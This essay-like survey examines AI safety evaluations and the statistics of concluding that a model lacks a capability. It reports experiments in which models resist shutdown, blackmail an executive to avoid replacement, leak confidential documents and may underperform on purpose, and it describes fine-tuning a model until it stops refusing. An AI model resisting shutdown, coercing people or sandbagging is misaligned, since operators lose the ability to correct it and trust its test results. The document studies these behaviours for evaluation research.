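In reply, Palisade agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, not a general will to survive. But it still found this explanation unsatisfying, and wanted a much better account of models' motives and how training shapes them.

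The two sides therefore disagreed less than the headlines about self-preservation implied. A model may resist shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its task, or because training has given it a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. Palisade's results fit the first explanation well and do not rule out the second. Even the first is a problem for an operator who wants to stop an agent, because people write prompts before they know what will go wrong and may not think to add that shutdown takes priority over everything else.

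Thorstad gives three further reasons not to infer a catastrophic risk from these results: the models were doing sums and had no chance to cause serious harm, this was one study of one task, and most of the resistance came from Grok 4. The last point holds only for the runs with added instructions, since o3 and GPT-5 also resisted shutdown in most runs without them. But Thorstad is right that continuing to do sums is very different from resisting shutdown in order to cause a catastrophe.

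### Lessons from the ape-language studies

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They find that researchers in both fields attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

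Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as a new compound word, but she may just have been naming the water and then the bird. Nim Chimpsky's signing also looked impressive until Herbert Terrace, who led the project, studied the recordings and found that Nim was often copying what his teachers had just signed.

The useless key in the maze experiment shows that a familiar object can influence a model even when it doesn't help reach the goal. An email about a secret affair, found minutes before a shutdown, could influence a language model in a similar way, because such models were trained on many stories in which a secret like this leads to blackmail.

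Anthropic's study has a better answer to the criticism than an anecdote would, because it used 100 runs per model and removed the supposed motive in its control condition. Several further controls would help:

- Keep the threat and the secret, but make blackmail useless, for instance by giving the executive no say over the replacement. A model that pursues a goal should stop, whereas one that completes a familiar story may carry on.
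- Offer a harmless option that works equally well, and see how often the model still chooses the harmful one.
- Fix the predictions and the scoring in advance, and then use new scenarios that nobody has adjusted to produce the behaviour.
- Repeat the test with different wording, names and settings, since Khan and colleagues found that small changes of format can reverse a result.

Anyone arguing that AI is safe should be careful with the comparison to ape language research. If Summerfield and colleagues are right, some of the evidence for scheming is poor, but that is not evidence that models don't scheme. Nim's failure to learn syntax supports a negative conclusion only because researchers had first given him a way to sign. A model that leaks confidential documents also harms their owner whether or not it "schemes" in a full human sense.

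### Why one model's record does not cover another

The models Anthropic tested behaved very differently in the same situation. When they faced both a goal conflict and replacement, 12 of the 16 blackmailed the executive in more than half of their runs, but Qwen3-235B did so in only 9 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in none. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama's rate to 12 per cent.

Someone who had tested only Qwen3-235B could reasonably say that it seldom blackmails in this scenario, but would be badly wrong to say the same of AI agents in general. One model's result also doesn't reliably predict the results of others from the same developer. OpenAI's GPT-4o blackmailed the executive in 15 per cent of runs, and its GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Neighbouring versions can differ just as much, as in Anthropic's leaking scenario, where Claude Sonnet 3.6 leaked documents in every run and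 Claude Sonnet 3.7 in only 4 per cent.

A model's record on one kind of misbehaviour also does not carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 3.7 hardly ever leaked, but it blackmailed the executive in 65 per cent of runs when it faced both a goal conflict and replacement. Qwen3-235B leaked often and blackmailed little. A claim that a system does not pursue goals harmfully therefore has to name the model, the version and the kind of harm, and anyone who relies on it has to repeat the tests when a company switches models.

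### Its own goals and the goals people give it

The strongest evidence here that a model might have a goal of its own comes from the runs in which Anthropic's researchers assigned no goal. They stated that the replacement would have the same priorities and perform better, so the model had no obvious task to protect. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86 per cent of runs. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well, or distrusted what the executive had written about the replacement. Anthropic could not tell how much each reason contributed. Four of the 16 models, including GPT-4.1, did not blackmail anyone in this condition.

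Assigned goals have a much clearer effect. In the leaking scenario, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with four opposing pairs of goals. It leaked documents under all eight, so it was not acting on one fixed political preference. The rate ranged from 84 per cent when its goal was to promote individual autonomy to 2 per cent when its goal was to put ethical principles first.

These experiments do not refute the claim that today's models have no goals of their own, but it remains unproven. The claim that models do not use harmful means to pursue goals they are given is false for many of the models tested, at least when no harmless means are available.

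The 2 per cent figure is also relevant to Hinton's argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep itself running. Thorstad replies that a system may have several goals, and that some, such as respect for human welfare, could outweigh self-preservation. The leaking scenario involved no threat of shutdown, but it suggests that the content of a goal can restrain how a model pursues it. A developer who wanted to rely on this would have to argue that the model has the right goals, rather than no goals, and show that those goals still outweigh the task when the two conflict.

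## Whether a failed test shows inability

In Everitt and colleagues' tower-building task, the models measured the blocks less carefully than they could have. Someone who saw only the finished towers would have underestimated them. Low effort is one of many reasons a capable system can fail a test, and most of the others have a practical remedy:

| Why a capable model may fail | Example | What testers can do |
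|---|---|---|
| Poor prompt | The model knows the grammar but mishandles a question about it | Reword the question, add worked examples |
| Missing tools | The model has to count letters but cannot run code | Supply the tools that users would have |
| Too few attempts | The model gets one try at something an attacker could repeat | Allow many tries |
| Too little computation | The run ends before the model could have finished | Raise the limit until scores stop rising |
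| Refusal | The model declines to answer questions about weapons | Test a version trained not to refuse |
| Output limit | The full answer is longer than the model can write | Accept a shorter form, such as a program |
| Faulty task | The puzzle has no solution | Solve it by other means first |

Models may also recognise a test or underperform on purpose, in which case a low score is poor evidence about their ability.

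### Side obstacles

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model which fails a test of some ability must lack it. In one of their examples, which resembles the false-belief test described earlier, researchers asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence. The answers often showed less grasp of grammar than the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences.

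A model can also fail a test it is capable of passing because it has too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that refines its internal state over several rounds before it answers. It had to say what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and then "had to get larger jars". After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Interference within the network can also cause failures. Small transformers trained on a kind of clock arithmetic had developed a general method of solving it, but answers they had memorised earlier interfered until further training removed them.

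It is not always clear whether an obstacle to passing a test is separate from the ability being tested. Some language models match people at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" When researchers shuffled the alphabet, the models did much worse, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly unless they can run code.

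For a safety argument, whether a user could remove the obstacle matters more than which side is right. If a model fails only because it cannot count, and anyone can give it a counting tool, the failure offers hardly any protection.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published the best-known recent claim of this kind. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models like o1 on four puzzles that could be made larger one step at a time:

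- **Tower of Hanoi:** move n disks from one peg to another, using a third, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers in a row by sliding and jumping, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving any actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
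- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks, as in the planning tests described earlier.

Each model gave 25 answers at each size, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the answer wrong.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

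The press picked up this finding about puzzles, and it became part of an argument about risk. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal article about the result headlined "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon".

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, raised three main objections. One was that Apple had marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution.

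Another objection concerned output length. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a full answer to the Tower of Hanoi needs roughly

10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens

A solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit. But 8 disks need only about 2,600, so the limit cannot explain a collapse with 8 disks. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

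Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models could write out the method, but not that they could have carried out all 32,767 moves themselves. The program is also a standard exercise that probably appeared many times in their training data.

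Apple's researchers revised their paper, dropping the unsolvable crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also had a good answer to the objection about length. The 8-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 or 50. A model that stopped only because the list was long would leave it unfinished, not make an illegal move. The researchers also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and its accuracy still collapsed.

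Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. They split the Tower of Hanoi into short stages, each starting where the last had ended, so the model never had to write a long answer. It still failed consistently with about 8 disks or more. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling with only 4 disks and often repeating the same loops of legal moves.

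The results for River Crossing were very different. Once the researchers used only solvable versions, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with five pairs in a boat for three, the largest group that can cross in a boat of that size. Apple had argued that the models it tested failed even with three pairs in a boat for two, but Gemini had little difficulty with two-person boats, so those failures were not common to all reasoning models.

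Part of Apple's finding therefore still holds. Several leading models of mid-2025 could not reliably write out a solution to a moderately large Tower of Hanoi, and neither output length nor a faulty puzzle explains this failure. The models may have chosen wrong moves or lost track of where the disks were. *LEAD* (2026) describes a way to tell these errors apart. Researchers give the model the best strategy and have it write both the next move and the resulting position, so they can check each separately.

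The surviving result is much too narrow to support the newspaper headline. GPT-5's 1,729-step plan for running a lift suggests that the barrier was not fundamental. Apple also withheld tools because it wanted to study the models' reasoning. That was sensible for its purpose, but a deployed agent could write Lawsen's short program and run it.

### What better elicitation adds

Researchers call the work of getting a model to show its full ability elicitation. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much various methods had added to the models of that time. To compare gains on different tests, they asked how much more computation a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement:

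compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The gain from an extra method is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the computation needed to train a model that does equally well without the method. For example, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

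| Method | What it adds | Estimated gain in one example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The model writes out its reasoning step by step | More than 9 on many tests |
| Tools | The model can calculate and look things up | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates |
| Harness | Copies of the model divide up the work, keep notes and learn from mistakes | More than 10 on a coding test |
| Choosing among answers | A trained checker picks the best of 100 attempts | More than 26 on a mathematics test |
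| Better fine-tuning data | A small model learns from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests |

Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Some methods made the model far more expensive to run, with the checker raising the cost up to 200 times. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single one. A gain on one test doesn't make a model better at everything, and they could not say how far the gains would add up. But their main point matters for negative claims, because far more people can afford to improve a model than to train one.

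The jump from 5 to 100 per cent on one of Meta's cybersecurity tests, mentioned earlier, came largely from a better harness. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that, with the new harness, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71 per cent of the test's memory flaws on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

More recent evidence shows that a model can fail a test because testers stop it too early. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first, so it hides a model's ability at the tasks that worry people most.

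AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on simulated attacks of 7 and 32 steps. Each tenfold increase in computation improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. If scores are still rising when the computing budget runs out, the test shows how far the model gets on that budget but doesn't establish its limit.

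### Recovering an ability the testers know is there

Testers who fail to bring out an ability usually cannot tell whether they missed it or it was never there. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to do their best when a prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They tried to restore the full ability without the password. Since they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of its ability they had recovered.

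Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one group of problems usually restored performance on others too, even when each group had a different password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered a great deal. When they came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often well below its own full ability, regardless of the number of demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's early tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

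The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where testers can recognise a right answer but cannot supply one. It recovered most of the ability to write code and to criticise faulty code. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a right answer that could be rewarded.

These results are good evidence that a serious attempt at fine-tuning would find a hidden ability like these. But a password is a simple switch, and the researchers had first trained the models to be especially good at the hidden tasks. An ability that nobody put there on purpose might be harder to bring out. In a toy experiment, models locked from the beginning of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the amount was still small.

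When fine-tuning does raise a score, the opposite worry is that it taught the model something new. Harding and Sharadin suggested that if very little fine-tuning brings out an ability, the model probably had it already. Two later papers try to measure "very little". *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap that fine-tuning would normally close. *Bits That Count* measures how much generalisable information a model picks up in training, and finds that a few bits from one example can be enough to bring out an ability the model already has. For an open model, though, it hardly matters whether an attacker's fine-tuning reveals a dangerous ability or creates it.

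### OpenAI's attempt to break its own claim

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) claims that the larger version did not reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the fine-tuning.

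"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" considers an attacker who has technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but who can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI researchers rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

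The biology results show how far refusals can lower a model's score below its actual ability. On one set of long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model did better than the human experts. The modified model still fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created extra training data for that task. It scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of OpenAI's own four tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation, the two models scored about the same.

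In cybersecurity the extra training made little difference. The model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but by no more than chance could explain, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also had the model imitate successful solutions and choose among several possible next steps, but no method added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system could not.

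Wallace and colleagues also looked at why the model failed. It misjudged time limits, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. These are general weaknesses of an agent, so it makes sense that training on hacking did not fix them. But a better harness might, and they list their simple harness as one reason they may have underestimated the model. Their training dataset was also fairly small and contained no newly discovered real-world vulnerabilities.

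An attacker might instead restore the biological material that OpenAI filtered out of the training text. The researchers did not try this, but they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model trained on about twice as much biological data. The two did about equally well, which suggests restoring the material would not bring quick gains.

The claim about cybersecurity is therefore fairly strong, at least for the methods of 2025. The claim about biology is weaker because it relies on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had never explained why o3 was below the High threshold, and a month earlier it had decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High. A model that scores about the same as o3 on some tests has little margin for error. OpenAI also left out the third risk it tracks, AI self-improvement, saying the model was nowhere near the threshold.

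Even so, this tested a negative claim far better than counting refusals would have. The researchers tried to disprove their own conclusion with tools that most attackers lack, and published both the failures and the methods they had not tried.

### What testing can and cannot establish

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a successful test puts a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failed test does not put an upper bound. Testers have no principled way to know when they have found everything a model can do. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might also learn what it lacks from material it reads while in use.

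They accept that testing could, in principle, rule out misuse of a current model. Testers need to find only what attackers could get the model to do, not everything it can do. Testers can gain an advantage over attackers by using versions without safety training, or by fine-tuning when attackers cannot. That advantage largely disappears if someone steals the model's parameters or the developer publishes them. OpenAI still had better training software than most people who download gpt-oss, but those people have unlimited time and can use methods invented after 2025.

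Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about systems that act on their own, because such a system might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out. Fine-tuning helps less with finding these abilities, because people cannot demonstrate what they cannot do themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues give the same warning about their own method. This limit already applies to some abilities, since nobody could have shown OpenAI's internal model how to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

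Developers also use tests to predict what later models will be able to do. They look for precursors, milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This method can fail if the dangerous ability appears before the next round of tests or at the same time as its precursor.

Failed tests can be strong evidence of inability, so Barnett and Thiergart go too far if they mean that failures never can be. A model probably lacks a skill if it still fails after fine-tuning on good human demonstrations, provided that such fine-tuning has reliably brought out similar skills that researchers had hidden. The evidence is much weaker if the testers only wrote a few prompts.

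### What a report should say about a failed test

Readers can judge a negative result only if they know how hard the testers tried. A report should therefore state:

- **Effort:** how many people worked on it, for how long and with what expertise, along with the number of attempts and the tokens allowed for each. It should also say whether scores were still rising at the end. A zero on a long cyberattack exercise means little without the token budget.
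- **Methods:** which prompts, tools, harnesses and kinds of fine-tuning the testers tried, how much each added, and which promising ones they left out.
- **Advantages over users:** whether the testers had a version that did not refuse, access to the parameters, or expert demonstrations. The report should set these against what users will have, such as more people, more time and better tools later on. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes this as a comparison of labour and skills.
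- **The task and the failures:** evidence that the task can be done within the limits, and an account of what went wrong in the attempts. Apple's unsolvable crossings would not have survived the first check.

A failed test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the same methods have brought out that ability in a model known to have it. The same is true of a failed search inside a model.

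## How many failures it takes to support "cannot"

Suppose testers have tried as hard as they reasonably can and the model still fails every attempt. What they can conclude depends on how many attempts they made, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will fail a hundred in a row about 90 per cent of the time. Statisticians therefore replace "cannot" with the claim that p < p₀, where p is the probability that the model succeeds on one attempt and p₀ is a threshold.

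### The bound when nothing succeeds

If the attempts are independent, a model with success rate p fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures, set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate per attempt, p, is no higher than the value at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. A model with a higher rate would fail every attempt in fewer than 5 per cent of such tests. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

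| Failures, with no successes | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 3 million | 0.0001% |

Doctors have used the shortcut for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations without a single death or complication. Chang (2026) stresses in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* that no finite run of failures can justify p = 0. Barnett and Thiergart are therefore right that failures don't establish an upper limit on what a model could ever do, but enough of them do bound its success rate under the conditions tested.

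Many tests are far too small to detect rare successes. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), practitioners commonly recommend suites of 10 to 50 varied cases. These are an easy way to find problems, but a model that failed all 50 cases could still have a success rate of nearly 6 per cent.

Long cyberattack exercises have the same problem because each attempt is expensive. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the AI Security Institute's report that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Ten attempts would usually reveal a 30 per cent success rate, since a model with that rate would fail all ten only about 3 per cent of the time. But a model with a 2 per cent success rate would fail all ten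 about 80 per cent of the time.

### How rare is rare enough

The right threshold depends partly on how many attempts people will make. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, a million attempts produce about 1,000 successes. To be 95 per cent confident that a million attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, testers need about 3 million failures, or three for every expected attempt. Successes also matter more when the attacker can recognise them. An attacker can check immediately whether malicious code works, but may need weeks in a laboratory to find out which of a thousand protocols is sound.

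No developer can run three tests for every request its users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information out of each failure. They measured the probability that a given prompt would draw out a harmful answer, instead of recording whether it did so once. Many prompts that seem to fail have a small but real chance of working. They converted each probability q into a score,

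score = −ln(−ln q)

and found that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. By fitting the line to the ten highest scores in a small test, they could estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to estimate the risk across 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is much better than assuming that a behaviour nobody saw in 900 prompts will never appear. However, the method relies on users' prompts resembling the test prompts, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers.

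### Power, and when to stop

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) applies this kind of reasoning to AI evaluations. It treats the negative claim as a hypothesis to be tested and derives exact results for any number of successes, including the test's power (the chance that it will support the claim if the claim is true).

A test with fewer than 2,995 trials cannot show that p is below 0.1 per cent, even if the model fails every trial. With exactly 2,995 trials, a single success means the test does not support the claim. A model whose true success rate is 0.01 per cent would pass this test 74 per cent of the time, but one at 0.05 per cent would pass only 22 per cent of the time, even though its rate is also below the threshold. Testers can allow a few successes if they run more trials. To give the model at 0.05 per cent an 80 per cent chance of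 passing, they would need about 19,400 trials and could allow up to 12 successes.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited evaluations with negative results were underpowered for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reached a similar conclusion about eight public test suites, most of which measure how often a model produces harmful answers. Seven were large enough to rule out a rate of 1 per cent, but none could rule out 0.1 per cent. A model that gives harmful answers 0.1 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of giving none on the 520 prompts in AdvBench, one of the suites. People can easily mistake an underpowered test's inconclusive result for a negative one, though it is not evidence that the model is dangerous either.

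Testers can save trials by checking the results as they come in. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential procedure needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. It builds on a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. Its formula, given in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026), keeps a running total after n trials and S successes:

L = S ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − S) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

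Here p₁ is a success rate comfortably below the threshold, p₀. If p₀ is 0.1 per cent and p₁ is 0.01 per cent, each failure adds about 0.0009 to the total, L, and each success subtracts 2.3, which is as much as 2,557 failures add. Testers might accept the negative claim when L reaches 3.0 and abandon it when L falls to −1.6. They would then wrongly clear a model with a 0.1 per cent success rate at most 5 per cent of the time, and fail to clear one with a 0.01 per cent success rate at most 20 per cent of the time. If every trial fails, they can stop after 3,327 trials. A fixed-length test with the same error limits needs about 4,740.

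Testers have to choose the stopping rule in advance. If they restarted the count after every success and stopped at the first run of 2,995 failures, a model with a success rate of 0.1 per cent would always produce such a run eventually, after about 19,000 trials on average. For testers who want to choose when to stop as they go, Chang recommends confidence sequences, which are wider intervals that remain valid whenever testing stops.

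### Testing several capabilities

Developers usually test for many dangerous capabilities at once. If a model has ten of them, each at exactly the threshold rate, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is about 40 per cent (assuming the tests are independent). The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With ten, each test may err only 0.5 per cent of the time, and the number of failures needed to rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent rises from 2,995 to

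ln 0.005 / ln 0.999 ≈ 5,296

for each capability, or nearly 53,000 in all. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction from Simes's test, which is less strict but depends on how the results are related to one another.

A developer needs the correction if it will treat each capability separately, for example by removing the cyber safeguards when the cyber test finds no cyber capability. If it claims only that all ten capabilities are absent, it can leave each test at 5 per cent. If even one is present, that claim is wrong, but the developer would make it only if the test for that capability missed it, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time.

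### What counts as a trial

All these numbers assume independent trials. Test prompts often come in families written from the same template, and a model that fails on one will probably fail on its siblings. Kaur uses a standard correction for this:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 2,995 prompts are worth about 881, and the bound rises from 0.1 to roughly 0.34 per cent. In the extreme case, running one prompt 2,995 times with the randomness switched off amounts to a single trial.

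The same problem affects people who attack a model by hand. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. To run a second, someone has to start again from the beginning.

Kaur gives an example from the Claude 2 model card. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses. Readers cannot calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

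The bound also covers only the kind of task the testers sampled. If a proxy task leaves out a tool that attackers would use, even a million failures don't bound the success rate of attackers who have that tool. Kaur compared two popular suites of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That is a problem for claims about ordinary use. The prompts may still resemble those of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts to check them against.

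Password-locked models, which perform poorly unless the prompt contains a password, show how far success rates can differ between testers and attackers. Someone sampling ordinary prompts could collect millions of failures, while someone with the password would succeed at once. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves a general limit on testing claims that a model is correct on every input. A model can make all its errors on a small set of inputs that nobody tries, so a limited number of tests cannot, in general, rule out errors without some knowledge of how the model works. The same difficulty applies to a claim that a model fails on every input. Random trials can support "this model rarely succeeds on tasks like these", which is weaker than "no prompt would make it succeed".

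### From a failed test to a probability

A 95 per cent confidence bound does not mean that the negative claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true. To calculate that chance, one needs two more numbers. The prior, π, is the probability that the model had the capability, judged before the test. The miss rate, m, is the chance that the whole test shows failure although the capability is present, for any of the reasons described earlier, such as a poor prompt or deliberate underperformance. If a model without the capability always fails, Bayes' theorem gives

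P(present | failed test) = πm / (πm + 1 − π)

Suppose there is a 50 per cent prior probability that a model has a capability, and a test misses the capability 30 per cent of the time when it is present. If the model fails the test, the probability that it has the capability is 0.15/0.65, or 23 per cent. With a miss rate of 2 per cent, the probability is 0.01/0.51, or 2 per cent.

| Chance of the capability before the test | After failure, miss rate 2% | After failure, miss rate 30% | After failure, miss rate 90% |
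|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 3% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% | 23% | 47% |
| 90% | 15% | 73% | 89% |

Repeating a test helps only if the repeats could miss the capability for different reasons. If a test has a miss rate of 30 per cent, one failure reduces a 50 per cent prior that the capability exists to 23 per cent. A second failure on a test with the same miss rate reduces it to 8 per cent if the misses are independent. But if both tests would miss the capability for the same reason, for instance because they used the same inadequate harness, the probability stays at 23 per cent.

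Under the formula, a failed test is evidence that a capability is absent whenever failure is more likely without the capability than with it. If models that lack the capability always fail, any miss rate below 100 per cent meets this condition. The common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong in such cases. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, so failing a test that misses the capability 90 per cent of the time is very weak evidence.

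Evidence of absence can also be stronger than many people expect. Kaur calculates that if AdvBench's 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds that the model's rate of harmful answers is 1 per cent rather than 0.5 per cent fall by a factor of about 14. Even one harmful answer would favour the lower rate by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1 per cent rate would be expected to give about five. But if the rates being compared are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, finding no harmful answers changes the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

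In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that absence counts as evidence only when researchers strongly expected to find something. Geologists who study the distant past seldom have such expectations, yet they often argue from missing evidence. Brewer thinks they are justified because these arguments give them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. That may be a good reason to continue an inquiry, but deciding whether to release a model requires judging how likely it is to have the capability, and a failed attempt to elicit the capability is only weak evidence of its absence if the attempt was unlikely to succeed anyway.

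### Where the miss rate comes from

The miss rate is the hardest of these numbers to obtain. Kaur proposes a positive control, in which testers run the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and record how often they find it. Kaur adds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. A password-locked model could serve as the reference model.

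A claim that the miss rate is low also needs evidence, and the zero-success bound applies to it. If testers find the capability in all of ten reference models, the miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 2 per cent, they would have to find the capability in 149 out of 149. Those models would also have to hide their abilities in similar ways to the model under test. If that model recognises tests and underperforms, the true miss rate would be higher than the rate measured on the reference models. In practice, testers who assume a miss rate of 2 per cent are usually relying on judgement rather than measurement.

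Better procedures can provide more evidence than extra trials. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. It would take about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary benchmark, with no harmful responses, to provide as much evidence that a model's harm rate was 0.05 rather than 0.1 per cent.

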